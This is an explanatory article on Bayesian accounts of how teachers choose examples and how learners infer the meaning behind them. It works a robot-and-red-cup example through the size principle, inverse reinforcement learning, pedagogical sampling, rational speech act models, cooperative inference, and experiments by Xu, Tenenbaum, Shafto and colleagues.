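# How teachers choose examples, and how learners infer what the teacher meant

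## Why does one example leave so much open?

Teaching by example means showing a learner one or more cases in the hope that the learner will pick up something general. A parent points at an animal and names it. The owner of a household robot puts one object where it belongs and expects the robot to put away the rest. Psychologists and computer scientists both treat the learner's task as inductive inference, or reasoning from a few cases to a wider rule, and now describe it with the same tools from probability theory.

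Any single example fits many rules. Suppose a child hears an adult say "dog" as Max, a Dalmatian, runs past. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) lists some of the meanings that would fit: all dogs, all mammals, all Dalmatians, Max alone, spotted things, running things, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. Yet children of two or three usually learn roughly the right meaning, often from only a few examples and without anyone telling them what is *not* a dog.

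### The red cup

For example, a person might want a robot to put certain objects on a shelf. A red cup, a red plate, a blue cup and a blue plate are on a table. The person shows the robot one object that belongs on the shelf, the red cup.

The robot considers three hypotheses about what the teacher means: "red things", "cups" and "red cups". All three include the red cup and exclude the blue plate, but the red plate belongs on the shelf only if the teacher means "red things", and the blue cup only if the teacher means "cups".

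Bayes' rule tells the robot how to revise its beliefs. Before the example, each hypothesis *h* has a prior probability P(*h*), here 1/3. The likelihood P(*d* | *h*) is the probability of seeing the example *d* if *h* is true. Multiplying the two, and dividing by the total over all hypotheses so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior probability, which is what the robot should believe afterwards:

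P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*d* | *h*′) P(*h*′)

The prior represents whatever the robot knew beforehand. The likelihood depends on how the example came about, which is easy to overlook. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) complain in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* that most models of learning never mention where the data come from.

### Weak and strong sampling

Under weak sampling, someone picks an object without regard to the concept and then labels it as in or out. If the person points with their eyes closed, they land on the red cup one time in four and label it "belongs", whichever hypothesis is true. The likelihood is therefore 1/4 under every hypothesis, and the robot still assigns 1/3 to each. A weak-sampling learner can still learn from examples, but only by ruling out hypotheses. If the person had pointed to the red plate and said "belongs", only "red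 things" would have remained.

Strong sampling means the person draws at random from the objects that belong to the concept. If the concept is "red things", the red cup comes up half the time, because the red plate is equally likely to be drawn. The red cup also comes up half the time if the concept is "cups". If the concept is "red cups", it comes up every time, because it is the only object that belongs.

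| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood, weak | Posterior, weak | Likelihood, strong | Posterior, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Cups | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Red cups | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |

"Red cups" gains probability because a smaller concept makes each of its members more likely to be drawn. Researchers call this the size principle. For *n* independent draws, the likelihood of a hypothesis that fits all of them is (1/size)^*n*, so the advantage of the smaller concept grows exponentially. If the person draws three times, putting the object back each time, and gets the red cup every time, the likelihoods are 1/8, 1/8 and 1, and the probability of "red cups" rises to 8/10. The robot's confidence that the blue cup belongs on the shelf equals its confidence in "cups", which falls from 1/3 before any example to 1/4 after one draw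 and 1/10 after three. All three draws are consistent with "cups", but drawing the red cup three times in a row would be unlikely if the blue cup were also eligible. Under weak sampling, the same three draws would leave each concept at 1/3.

The size principle alone is not enough for a learner to generalise. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who gave equal prior probability to every possible set of objects would always prefer the set containing exactly the examples seen so far, and so would never generalise. A learner needs a short list of sensible hypotheses first, and in the red cup case we gave the robot that list.

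### Three Dalmatians

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people narrow their guesses in this way. They showed 22 students photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles and introduced a puppet, Mr. Frog, who speaks another language. On each trial the students saw either one or three objects with a made-up name such as "fep", then picked out the other feps from an array of 24 pictures.

After a single example, such as one Dalmatian, the students chose 96% of the matches of the same narrow kind (other Dalmatians), 76% of those at the everyday level (other dogs) and 9% of those at the broad level (other animals). These figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles. After three near-identical examples, the students still chose 95% of the narrow matches but only 16% of the everyday-level ones. Three different breeds of dog raised the everyday-level figure to 91%, and after three different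 animals the students chose 87% of the other animals. The drop to 16% is interesting because three Dalmatians rule out no meaning that one Dalmatian had left open, so a learner who only crossed off contradicted hypotheses would have had no reason to change their mind.

Three- and four-year-olds did much the same with toys, though their answers were noisier. In the first experiment with children, everyday-level choices fell from 31% after one example to 13% after three similar ones. The children who saw three toys had also heard the new word three times, so in a further experiment the experimenter named the single toy three times. The gap persisted, with everyday-level choices at 40% after one toy and 6% after three. The children apparently responded to the number of examples rather than to how often they heard the word.

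Researchers have disagreed about this result. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning words in space and time*, argued that it came from memory and attention, because people who see three similar pictures side by side tend to compare them and notice the details they share. When they showed the pictures one at a time, the effect reversed. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, then ran 12 online experiments with 50 people each, varying the timing of the pictures and several other details that differed between the two earlier studies. They reproduced both findings and traced the disagreement to the order of the trials. When the single-example trials came first, the effect was large regardless of how the pictures were shown, with Cohen's *d* (the difference between conditions in units of standard deviation) between 1.10 and 1.43. When the three-example trials came first,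 the effect disappeared or turned slightly negative.

Lewis and Frank suggest that someone who has already seen three Dalmatians treats the next one as a fourth example. This is plausible, although they concede that a new name on the later trial should have stopped people from connecting the trials, and it did not. In any case, trial order cannot explain the results with children, because Xu and Tenenbaum gave the one-example and three-example trials to separate groups.

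Other evidence fits the theory less well. *When More Evidence Makes Word Learning Less Suspicious* (2011) reports that the effect was weaker in children who knew more about the categories, and that it disappeared when the experimenter kept stressing the new names. Outside word learning, Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often, but still not consistently, when he made strong sampling explicit. The size principle therefore seems a fair guide to the direction in which people revise their guesses about names, but a much less certain one to how far they revise them or what they do in other tasks.

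### From concepts to rewards

To decide how to act, a robot needs some measure of how well it is doing. A reward function provides one by scoring states or actions by how much they are wanted. The hypothesis "cups" becomes a reward function that gives one point for every cup on the shelf and nothing for plates.

Tasks usually take several steps, and the standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the world got there. Most versions also include a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

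Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for good behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem for optimal behaviour. They wanted the reward partly because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A robot that had only memorised the movement of an arm towards the shelf would fail if somebody moved the shelf.

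A demonstration (a sequence of actions that a learner observes) leaves the expert's reward function even more uncertain than one red cup leaves the teacher's meaning. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration perfectly and explains nothing. Many other reward functions fit as well as the true one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can come close to an expert's performance, as measured by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. This is reassuring for a robot that will keep working in the expert's conditions, but less so for one that will meet a blue cup when the expert handled only red ones.

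Real people also make mistakes, and a model that assumed perfect behaviour would break down at the first slip. A common remedy is to treat the person as a noisily optimal actor, who takes better actions more often than worse ones:

P(action | state) ∝ exp(Q(state, action) / temperature)

Q stands for the long-run value of taking an action now and acting well afterwards. In the university lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh writes it as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states that may follow. The temperature controls how random the actor's choices are. Near zero, the actor almost always takes the best action, choosing evenly among any that tie. At very high temperatures, the actor chooses more or less at random.

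To apply the formula to the red cup example, suppose the person makes a single move, putting one of the four objects on the shelf, and gets a reward of 1 if the object belongs there and 0 if it does not. There are no later steps, so Q equals that reward. At a temperature near zero, a person who wants "red cups" picks the red cup almost every time, and a person who wants "cups" picks it half the time. A robot that sees the red cup go on the shelf therefore assigns probability 1/2 to "red cups" and 1/4 to each of the others, as under strong sampling. At a very high temperature, the person is equally likely to pick any of the four objects whatever they want, so the robot's probabilities stay at 1/3 each. A temperature of 1 gives about 0.39 for "red cups" and 0.30 for each of the others. Watching someone act thus leaves the robot about as uncertain as being given an example, and the temperature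 it assumes determines where its probabilities fall between those of the two sampling rules.

### A photograph of the finished task

Sometimes the person sends a picture of the result, such as a photograph of the shelf with the red cup on it, instead of demonstrating the task. This is a goal example, an instance or picture of a finished task that shows a learner what is wanted.

A photograph leaves out the actions and adds a lot of detail. The cup stands on the left, its handle points at the wall, and a lamp is on. Suppose the picture has ten such yes-or-no features, and the person might care about any combination of them, including all or none. Then 2^10, or 1,024, hypotheses fit the photograph. With equal priors, each feature remains as likely to matter as not under weak sampling. Under strong sampling, if every combination of features is equally common in the world, the probability that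 any given feature matters rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This applies to the lamp as much as to the colour of the cup. Three photographs from the same evening, all with the lamp on, would raise the probability that the lamp matters to 8/9. The robot would be reasoning correctly, but from the false premise that the photographer drew those three pictures at random from all acceptable shelves.

People seem to take account of where their examples come from. In another 2007 study, Xu and Tenenbaum showed learners three labelled objects of the same narrow kind. Either a knowledgeable teacher had picked all three, or the learners had picked two of them themselves. Learners generalised more narrowly when the teacher chose. Lewis and Frank repeated the study five times in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016). Only two of the five attempts were statistically significant on their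 own, but all five found differences in the same direction. Pooling them with the original data gave an effect size of 0.53, compared with 1.49 for the adults in the original study.

Strong sampling assumes only that the teacher knows the concept. Shafto and colleagues observe that strong and weak sampling both treat the example as the outcome of a fairly uninformative random process, whereas a person who is teaching picks examples that will help the learner reach the right hypothesis. Choosing examples this way is called pedagogical sampling. A robot that relies on either rule can calculate how probable the red cup was, but it can't account for why the teacher chose it from the four objects within reach.

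## How can a learner infer more than an example literally says?

A person who wants all the red things on the shelf could show the robot the red cup, but the red plate would work better because it fits no other concept on the robot's list. Likewise, the blue cup would work better for a person who wants all the cups. The red cup is the best choice only for someone who wants red cups. So if the person shows the red cup and the robot believes they are trying to help, it can treat the fact that they didn't choose the red plate or the blue cup as evidence for "red cups".

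Shafto and colleagues turned this argument into two equations. Write L(*h* | *d*) for the learner's belief in hypothesis *h* after seeing example *d*, and T(*d* | *h*) for the probability that a teacher who has *h* in mind shows *d*. A pedagogical teacher, who chooses examples to inform the learner, favours those that would make the learner believe the right hypothesis:

T(*d* | *h*) ∝ L(*h* | *d*)^α

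A pragmatic learner, who assumes that the teacher is pedagogical, applies Bayes' rule with the teacher's choice as the likelihood:

L(*h* | *d*) ∝ T(*d* | *h*) P(*h*)

Each equation depends on the other's result, so the calculation needs a starting point. Suppose α is 1 and the teacher expects the learner to assume strong sampling. That learner would give "red things" a probability of 1/4 after seeing the red cup and 1 after seeing the red plate. A teacher of "red things" therefore shows the red cup with probability 1/5 and the red plate with probability 4/5. A teacher of "cups" also shows the red cup with probability 1/5, and a teacher of "red cups" always shows it. A robot that knows all this and sees the red cup compares likelihoods of 1/5, 1/5 and 1, and gives "red cups" a probability of 5/7, compared with 1/2 under strong sampling.

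The exponent α controls how strongly the teacher favours better examples. When α is 0, the teacher chooses evenly among all examples that fit, which in the red cup case is strong sampling. When it is 1, the teacher shows each example in proportion to the belief it would produce. As α goes to infinity, the teacher comes to show only the best example, or to choose evenly among those that tie.

| α | Probability that a teacher of "red things" shows the red cup | Learner's belief in "red cups" after seeing it |
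|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 5/7 |
| 2 | 1/17 | 17/19 |
| ∞ | 0 | 1 |

A very high α seems best only when the teacher knows exactly how the learner will react. Shafto and colleagues preferred the softer rule because it still works when the teacher is somewhat wrong about the learner, and they kept α at 1 for all their results.

The model does more than strengthen the size principle. In a small example from Shafto and colleagues, the concepts are segments of a line and the teacher shows a pair of labelled points. Every concept fits exactly three pairs, so all the concepts are the same size, and random sampling from a concept gives each of its pairs a probability of 1/3. For one concept, two of the three pairs also fit a rival, and the third fits no other concept. One round of the calculation raises the probability of the unambiguous pair to 1/2 and lowers that of the other two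 to 1/4 each.

The same reasoning applies to actions. *Learning from others*, by Shafto, Goodman and Frank, describes Bob pressing two buttons on a box at once, after which a light comes on. The light might need only the first button, only the second, or both, and the physical evidence alone leaves these three possibilities equally likely. If Bob knows the box and wants the light on, he must press both buttons when both are necessary, but he could have pressed just one when one is enough. Assuming he is equally likely to choose any press that works, the probability that the box needs both rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If Bob makes the same press to show somebody how the box works, an onlooker can be much more confident that it needs both, because pressing both would be a confusing way to show that one is enough.

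### Reasoning about each other's reasoning

The teacher in the red cup calculation expected a learner who assumed strong sampling, but the robot's reasoning is now more sophisticated than that. A teacher who knows this will find the red cup an even worse example of "red things", because it now gives the robot a belief of only 1/7 in that meaning. The teacher therefore shows the red cup only 1/8 of the time when teaching "red things", and the robot's belief in "red cups" rises to 4/5. Another round raises it to 11/13. After *k* rounds the remaining doubt is 2/(3*k* + 4), which shrinks towards zero so slowly that the robot would need 66 rounds to reach 99%.

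Mathematicians call this procedure fixed-point iteration, and the point where another round changes nothing is a fixed point. Any fixed point solves both equations, so the teacher chooses examples well for this learner and the learner correctly interprets this teacher's choices.

People don't work through 66 rounds of "she knows that I know" to interpret an example. Shafto and colleagues stress that their equations describe where such reasoning would end up, and that people might get there without explicit recursion. They suggest that someone who has already taught a concept may remember which examples they chose and later, as a learner, consult that memory instead of working everything out again. They say this could explain why people in their experiments matched the model more closely as learners when they had first been teachers.

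The equations usually have several solutions, and the starting distribution determines which one the iteration reaches. Suppose every teacher always showed the red cup, whatever concept they meant. A learner who expected this would keep the probability of each concept at 1/3. Teacher and learner would also stay at this solution, because an example that starts with probability zero still has probability zero in every later round.

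Less extreme starting points can matter too. Suppose a red cup and a red plate both fit two hypotheses, "red things" and "breakable things". If the learner starts out thinking that a teacher of "red things" picks the cup 60% of the time and a teacher of "breakable things" picks it 40% of the time, further rounds leave those numbers unchanged, as they would a 50–50 split. The recursion here preserves any slight preference the teacher and learner start with, but it can't create a convention.

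Shafto and colleagues deal with this by starting from unbiased random sampling. They use weak sampling where the teacher can give negative examples and strong sampling where the teacher can't. With the four objects on the table, the choice affects the probability of "red cups" in the early rounds, but it tends to 1 either way. If the teacher may only show things that belong, starting from weak sampling gives a probability of 2/3 after one round and 7/9 after two.

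### Words instead of objects

Linguists had studied a similar problem for decades. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume that speakers are cooperative and infer their meaning from what they chose to say. If someone says that some of the students passed, listeners usually conclude that not all of them did, even though the sentence would still be true if all had.

The rational speech act model describes this inference using probabilities. In this model, listeners interpret an utterance by asking why the speaker chose it over the alternatives. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) illustrates this with three faces. One has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. A speaker wants to identify her friend among them and can say only "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat".

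The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who takes the words at face value and rules out whatever would make them false:

Lit(*w* | *u*) ∝ P(*w*) if utterance *u* is true of *w*, and 0 otherwise

Here *w* is the state of the world, in this case which face is the friend. On hearing "glasses", the literal listener assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two faces with glasses, and on hearing "hat", it assigns probability 1 to the only face with a hat.

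The speaker then weighs how much each utterance would tell the literal listener against the effort of saying it:

S(*u* | *w*) ∝ exp(α [log Lit(*w* | *u*) − cost(*u*)])

With α at 1 and no penalty for using either word, a speaker whose friend has both a hat and glasses says "hat" 2/3 of the time and "glasses" 1/3 of the time. A speaker whose friend has only glasses always says "glasses".

Finally, the pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice:

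L(*w* | *u*) ∝ S(*u* | *w*) P(*w*)

A listener who hears "glasses" now assigns probability 3/4 to the face with only glasses. In effect, the listener has reasoned that the speaker would probably have mentioned a hat if there had been one.

Without costs, exp(α log Lit) is the same as Lit raised to the power α, so the speaker is a pedagogical teacher who uses words instead of objects. The new cost term is useful for teaching as well. Suppose the red plate is at the bottom of a full dishwasher, and fetching it has a cost of log 4, or about 1.4 on the model's scale. A teacher of "red things" is then equally likely to show the cup or the plate. After seeing the red cup, a robot that knows about the dishwasher gives "red cups" a probability of 10/17, or about 0.59, compared with 0.71 when every object was equally easy to reach. An example is weaker evidence about what the teacher meant if it was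 simply the easiest one to reach. Goodman and Frank describe experiments in which listeners adjusted their interpretations when some messages cost the speaker more money or were harder to type.

*Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) is the best-known test of the model. The researchers recruited 745 people online and showed each person three objects that differed in two respects, such as colour and shape. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group of 263 heard a word such as "blue" and bet on which object the speaker meant. The remaining 276 made the same bet after hearing that the speaker had used a word they didn't know. Their bets measured how much each object stood out regardless of the word, and served as the model's prior.

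When all words have equal costs and α is 1, the model predicts that speakers choose words in inverse proportion to the number of objects they fit, which is the size principle applied to words. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green circle. A speaker who means the blue square should say "square" 2/3 of the time and "blue" 1/3 of the time. A speaker who means the blue circle should say "blue" or "circle" equally often. If all three objects stand out equally, a listener who hears "blue" should assign a 60% probability to the blue circle and 40% to the blue square.

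The speaker group's average bets correlated with these predictions at 0.98, and the listener group's at 0.99. The listener correlation fell to 0.87 when Frank and Goodman dropped the cases where the model predicted a bet of 0 or 100, which need the least subtle reasoning.

A close fit doesn't show that listeners reason this way, though, because a simpler model might fit as well. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) ran three experiments and compared the rational speech act model with a model of a literal listener, who uses only the words' meanings and how much each object stands out. The rational speech act model fitted listeners' answers well, but no better than the literal model. Speakers chose informative words, but listeners seldom took advantage of this.

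Listeners who go beyond the literal meaning may not be assuming that the speaker is helpful. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* describes a listener who assumes only that the speaker picks a true message at random. This is strong sampling applied to words, and it is enough to solve the easier games of this kind. In the game with the faces, such a listener would assign a probability of 2/3 to the face with only glasses after hearing "glasses", so choosing that face is weak evidence of more elaborate reasoning.

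Goodman and Frank's version stops after one round. They acknowledge that people could reason further, but the evidence that people do so is mixed. In several experiments they review, people performed at chance when a game required deeper recursion, although about 15% of participants in one more complex game showed signs of it. So an ordinary human learner would probably conclude something closer to the 5/7 that a robot reaches after one round than to the near-certainty of the fixed point.

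### Rows and columns

The red cup calculation can also be written as a matrix, a table with a row for each example and a column for each hypothesis. Dividing each row by its total gives the beliefs of a learner with equal priors, and dividing each column by its total gives the choices of a teacher with α = 1. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, call the combined problem cooperative inference and solve it by alternating between the two steps. Mathematicians had already studied this procedure, known as Sinkhorn iteration, for other purposes.

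The three numbers in each cell below are the probabilities that the teacher shows the object under strong sampling, after one round, and in the limit. The blue plate has no row because it fits none of the concepts.

| Object shown | Red things | Cups | Red cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup | 1/2, 1/5, 0 | 1/2, 1/5, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Red plate | 1/2, 4/5, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Blue cup | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 4/5, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

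In the limit, each concept has its own object, so the learner can't misunderstand. Yang and colleagues measure success by the probability that the learner recovers the concept the teacher had in mind, averaged over concepts. They call the limit of this probability the cooperative index. In the red cup example, the probability is 0.58 under strong sampling, 0.79 after one round and 1 in the limit.

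They also proved that, for a matrix with as many examples as hypotheses, the index equals 1, a perfect score, exactly when there is only one way to pair every example with a different hypothesis that it fits. The red plate fits only "red things" and the blue cup fits only "cups", which leaves the red cup for "red cups". "Red things" and "breakable things" allow two pairings, because the cup and the plate each fit both.

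Yang and colleagues' proof of convergence covered only square matrices. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, showed that the procedure converges for any number of examples and hypotheses, provided every example fits at least one hypothesis and every hypothesis has at least one example. Removing the red plate, for instance, leaves two objects to teach three concepts. The learner then takes the blue cup to mean "cups" and the red cup to mean "red things" or "red cups" with equal probability, and the index falls to 2/3.

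Their paper also explains the 66 rounds. Convergence is slow when the matrix contains positive entries that belong to no complete pairing, because the procedure shrinks them only gradually. In the red cup example, these entries are the chances that a teacher of "red things" or "cups" shows the red cup. Deleting both entries at the outset would lead to the same limit in a single step.

In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) brought many of these models into one framework by treating communication as optimal transport. This is the problem of turning one distribution into another with the least work, which Gaspard Monge first posed in the eighteenth century about moving piles of earth. In the framework, a teacher favors examples that are easy to provide and would make the learner believe the right hypothesis. The solution is again the limit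 of row and column scaling, and this now holds for any priors. Shafto and colleagues' model runs the scaling to convergence, while rational speech act models stop after one or two steps.

Stopping the recursion early can change what a listener infers. Suppose three apples are on a table, some of them red, and "two are red" literally means that at least two are. With full recursion, each number word takes its exact meaning, so "two" means exactly two and the listener always recovers the right number. With one round, the listener succeeds only half the time. Wang and colleagues consider the exact reading closer to how people behave, which is some evidence for deeper reasoning. But people may have learned that "two" usually means exactly two, without any recursion on the spot. For "some", full recursion and one round both predict that listeners will infer "not all".

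### When teacher and learner differ

So far, the teacher and the learner have worked from the same matrix. They have considered the same hypotheses, held the same priors and known which examples were available, and each has known that the other knew this. Real teachers and learners never match exactly in all these ways.

Suppose the red plate is in another room and the teacher can't show it, but the robot thinks it was within reach. After one round of reasoning, the robot gives "red cups" a probability of 5/7. If it had known the plate was out of reach, it would have given "red cups" and "red things" 6/13 each. More rounds make the error worse, because the robot approaches certainty about "red cups" when it should approach an even split between the two.

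Priors have a milder effect. If both sides think "red cups" slightly less likely than the others, at 0.30 against 0.35 each, the robot's belief after one round is 0.67 instead of 0.71. In the limit it is 0.90 instead of 1. Whenever the prior for "red cups" is below 1/3 and the others share the rest equally, the limit is exactly three times the prior. This agrees with the 2019 paper by Wang and colleagues, which proved that the outcome changes continuously with the priors and the matrix. The effects of differences between teacher and learner therefore shrink to zero as the differences do.

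Some differences in the robot's starting beliefs stop mattering after enough rounds. If the robot started out believing that a teacher of "red things" shows the red cup 90% of the time instead of half the time, its belief in "red cups" after one round would be 0.69 instead of 0.71. With more rounds the difference would disappear, because the probability it was wrong about goes to zero either way.

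Other small differences can also have large effects. Suppose the robot thinks that a teacher who wants only red cups will show the red plate by mistake one time in a hundred. The red plate could now stand for "red cups" and the red cup for "red things", so a second complete pairing exists, and the limit for "red cups" drops from 1 to 0.91. A slip of one in ten thousand would still leave a doubt of about 1%. The doubt is roughly the square root of the chance of a slip, so it can be many times larger than that chance. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto note that, in general, no fixed multiple of the initial difference bounds the final one.

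When the robot alone allows for the one-in-a-hundred slip, the average chance of recovering the right concept falls from 1 to 0.94 under full recursion, and from 0.79 to 0.78 after one round. Full recursion loses more here but still communicates better. In larger simulations, published in 2019, Wang and colleagues generated random matrices with 100 examples and 100 hypotheses and altered 3% of the entries for one side only. The one-step version lost more effectiveness than full recursion as the alterations grew. So the theory gives some reason to expect deeper reasoning to keep working despite small misunderstandings, although the red cup example shows that this depends on which entries the two sides disagree about.

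Small differences between the teacher's and learner's assumptions do more harm as α increases and both sides favor the best option more strongly. Suppose the cup and the plate both fit "red things" and "breakable things", but the teacher associates the cup more with "red things", at 51 to 49, while the learner associates it very slightly more with "breakable things". When α is 1, this difference hardly matters, and the learner is right about half the time, as by guessing. If both sides always choose the best option, the teacher always shows the cup for "red things" and the learner always takes it to mean "breakable things". Wang and colleagues proved the general version of this result, which supports Shafto and colleagues' preference for a softer rule.

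People may also disagree about how much reasoning is involved. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* compares adults and children as speakers in reference games and finds that listeners take the speaker's reasoning ability into account. A sensible robot would likewise infer less from a toddler's choice of cup than from a professional trainer's.

These robustness results concern small changes to the numbers in a matrix whose rows and columns the teacher and learner already share. They don't apply when the teacher's meaning is missing from the learner's list. If the person wants "things that survive the dishwasher" on the shelf, and chooses the red cup because it is the sturdiest object on the table, the robot will still divide its belief among "red things", "cups" and "red cups". Each further round of reasoning will make it more confident in "red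 cups".

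## Do adults choose and interpret examples this way?

If people reason as the model suggests, someone teaching "red things" should usually pick the red plate over the red cup. A learner who sees the red cup should also draw a stronger conclusion after hearing that a teacher chose it. Shafto and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction with what they call teaching games. Some participants knew a concept and chose examples of it for a learner, while others saw examples and guessed the concept. Nobody had a live partner, so teachers imagined their learners, and learners relied on what the experimenters told them about where the examples came from.

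### Corners and edges

The first game used rectangles on a square board. The teacher could see the rectangle and clicked on points, which the computer marked with a green circle if inside the rectangle and a red cross if outside. Of the 73 students, 18 taught first and then played the learner, and 26 only learned from points that they believed a teacher had chosen. The other 29, a control group, picked their own points without knowing where the rectangle was, found out whether each was inside, and then drew their guess. The analysis covers the trials with two points.

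A learner needs six points to be certain of the rectangle from the points alone: two inside at opposite corners and four just outside, one for each edge. A learner who knows that a teacher chose the points can do without most of these. The researchers' model divides the board into a six-by-six grid and allows 196 rectangles. Suppose the right one is a three-by-three block near the middle, and the learner sees two inside points at its opposite corners. Those points fit 25 rectangles. A learner who assumes weak sampling gives each of the 25 a probability of 4%. One who assumes strong sampling gives the right rectangle about 13%, because it is the smallest. A learner who is sure that teachers always mark opposite corners can identify it from the two points. If the points had instead been in the block's centre square and a square next to it, they would have fitted at least 70 rectangles.

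The teachers chose examples much as the model predicts. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points they placed inside a rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of the points they placed outside were in the nearest of three bands around it.

Learners who believed a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points in the corners, whether or not they had taught first. They also drew the edges close to any outside points, while the control group did neither.

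The results were less consistent when one point was inside the rectangle and the other outside. Students who had taught first still tended to put the inside point in a corner, but those who had only learned from a teacher tended not to, as did the control group. Familiarity with the rectangles can't explain this difference, because the other groups had looked at the same ones without choosing points. The students who taught first may have remembered their own choices as teachers, or they may have thought harder about the problem.

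The learning half of this game is weaker evidence than the teaching half. The control group saw different points and heard a different story, so either difference could have changed their guesses. Shafto and colleagues also accept that strong sampling predicts fairly tight rectangles around two inside points, though less tight than their own model predicts.

### The same lines with a different story

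The second experiment dealt with both problems. The researchers laid out 27 cards, each showing a line between 8 and 22 millimetres long, most of them close to the average of 14.5. They asked 28 students to each pick three cards that would teach somebody which lengths were common. Nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long line. Picking at random would give such a set about 18% of the time, if the six shortest lines count as short and the six longest as long. The model favours these sets because the middle line shows what is typical and the outer two show the range.

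Another 84 people then saw three lines and rated how likely nine new lines were to belong to the same category. Some saw sets that the teachers had picked, and others saw random sets. Within each group, the experimenters told some people that a teacher had picked the lines and the rest that the lines were a random sample, so some people in each group were told the wrong source.

Varying the real source and the stated source of the lines independently separates two opposing effects. Teachers' sets are more spread out than random ones, which leads learners to accept a wider range of new lines. Believing that a teacher picked the set should lead them to accept a narrower range, because a teacher would have shown a longer line if much longer lines belonged. If everyone had been told the true source, the two effects would have partly cancelled out. This design lets the experimenters change the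 stated source while keeping the lines the same. In the red cup example, changing only the stated source should raise a robot's belief in "red cups" from 1/2 to 5/7.

| Who really picked the lines | What learners heard | Predicted and observed breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Random sample | Broadest |
| Random sample | Random sample | Second broadest |
| Teacher | Teacher | Third broadest |
| Random sample | Teacher | Narrowest |

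People generalised less broadly when they believed a teacher had picked the lines (F(1,80) = 10.70, or a Cohen's *d* of about 0.7 if the groups were of similar size). The lines' actual source also had an effect (F(1,80) = 6.41), and there was no sign that either effect depended on the other. Strong sampling can't explain the effect of the story, because both stories describe lines that belong to the category. This is the clearest evidence in the three experiments that learners take a teacher's intentions into account.

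### Which switch causes what

In the third experiment, which was about causes, the researchers showed 86 students diagrams of three variables with made-up names such as "ziffing". Arrows showed which variables could turn on others. In a common-cause structure, one variable turns on the other two. In a chain, the first turns on the second, which turns on the third. In a common-effect structure, either of two variables can turn on the third. The connections sometimes failed, and variables sometimes came on by themselves.

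Thirty of the students taught before they learned. For each structure, they chose two actions, each switching on one variable, to show a learner who couldn't see the arrows. For a common effect, the model most often switches on each of the two causes, and for a chain, the first variable and then the second. No two actions can fully identify a common cause, because some chain would produce the same results, and here the model most often switches on the cause twice.

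The students' choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96 for common effects, 0.94 for chains and 0.97 for common causes. Each correlation is based on only six possible pairs of actions, so a model that predicts the most popular one or two pairs correctly will score highly even if it is wrong about the rest.

In the learning half, the researchers were most interested in results that fit more than one structure. If somebody switches on the same variable twice and everything comes on both times, the structure could be a common cause or a chain. A teacher teaching a chain would probably have used the second action on the middle variable, so repeating the first action suggests a common cause. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the actions favoured the common cause, whether or not they had taught first. The 26 students in the control group, who heard that the person choosing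 the actions was trying to work out the structure, showed no significant preference.

The other cases were less clear. In one, the first action turned everything on and the second turned on nothing else. Both teacher groups again favoured a common cause, but so did the control group, even though Shafto and colleagues later write that their controls showed none of the predicted effects. Students who had taught first showed a stronger preference than the controls (p < 0.01), while the difference between the other teacher group and the controls was borderline (p = 0.054). In two further cases with surprising results, such as an action that turned everything on the first time and failed the second, only the students who had taught first drew the predicted conclusions.

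Some of the tests also appear to count several ratings by the same person as separate observations. One has 178 degrees of freedom, which is too many for 30 people contributing one observation each. The results that only just reach significance, including those for the surprising cases, therefore deserve little weight.

### Clear cases first

People who taught rectangles placed their outside points right next to the edge, but earlier research had found teachers doing almost the reverse. In *Teaching by Examples*, Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues (1997) had 412 people across four experiments learn a category and then teach it to someone else. The teachers largely agreed on the order of their examples, starting with several ideal members of the category, then an ideal non-member, and finally borderline cases.

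This order seems to help people learn. In a further experiment with 60 people, Avrahami and colleagues compared typical sequences with others that emphasised the category's borders or dealt with one dimension at a time. People learned most efficiently from the typical sequences.

Shafto and colleagues think their model can accommodate these findings. The pictures in the 1997 experiments were semicircles that varied in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. Small differences were hard to see, so a learner could easily mistake a borderline example for one on the other side of the border. When the researchers added such errors to the model's learner, the model's teacher also tended to choose positive examples well away from the border. For the same reason, someone teaching "red things" to a robot with a poor camera would do better to show it a bright red plate than a reddish-orange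 one.

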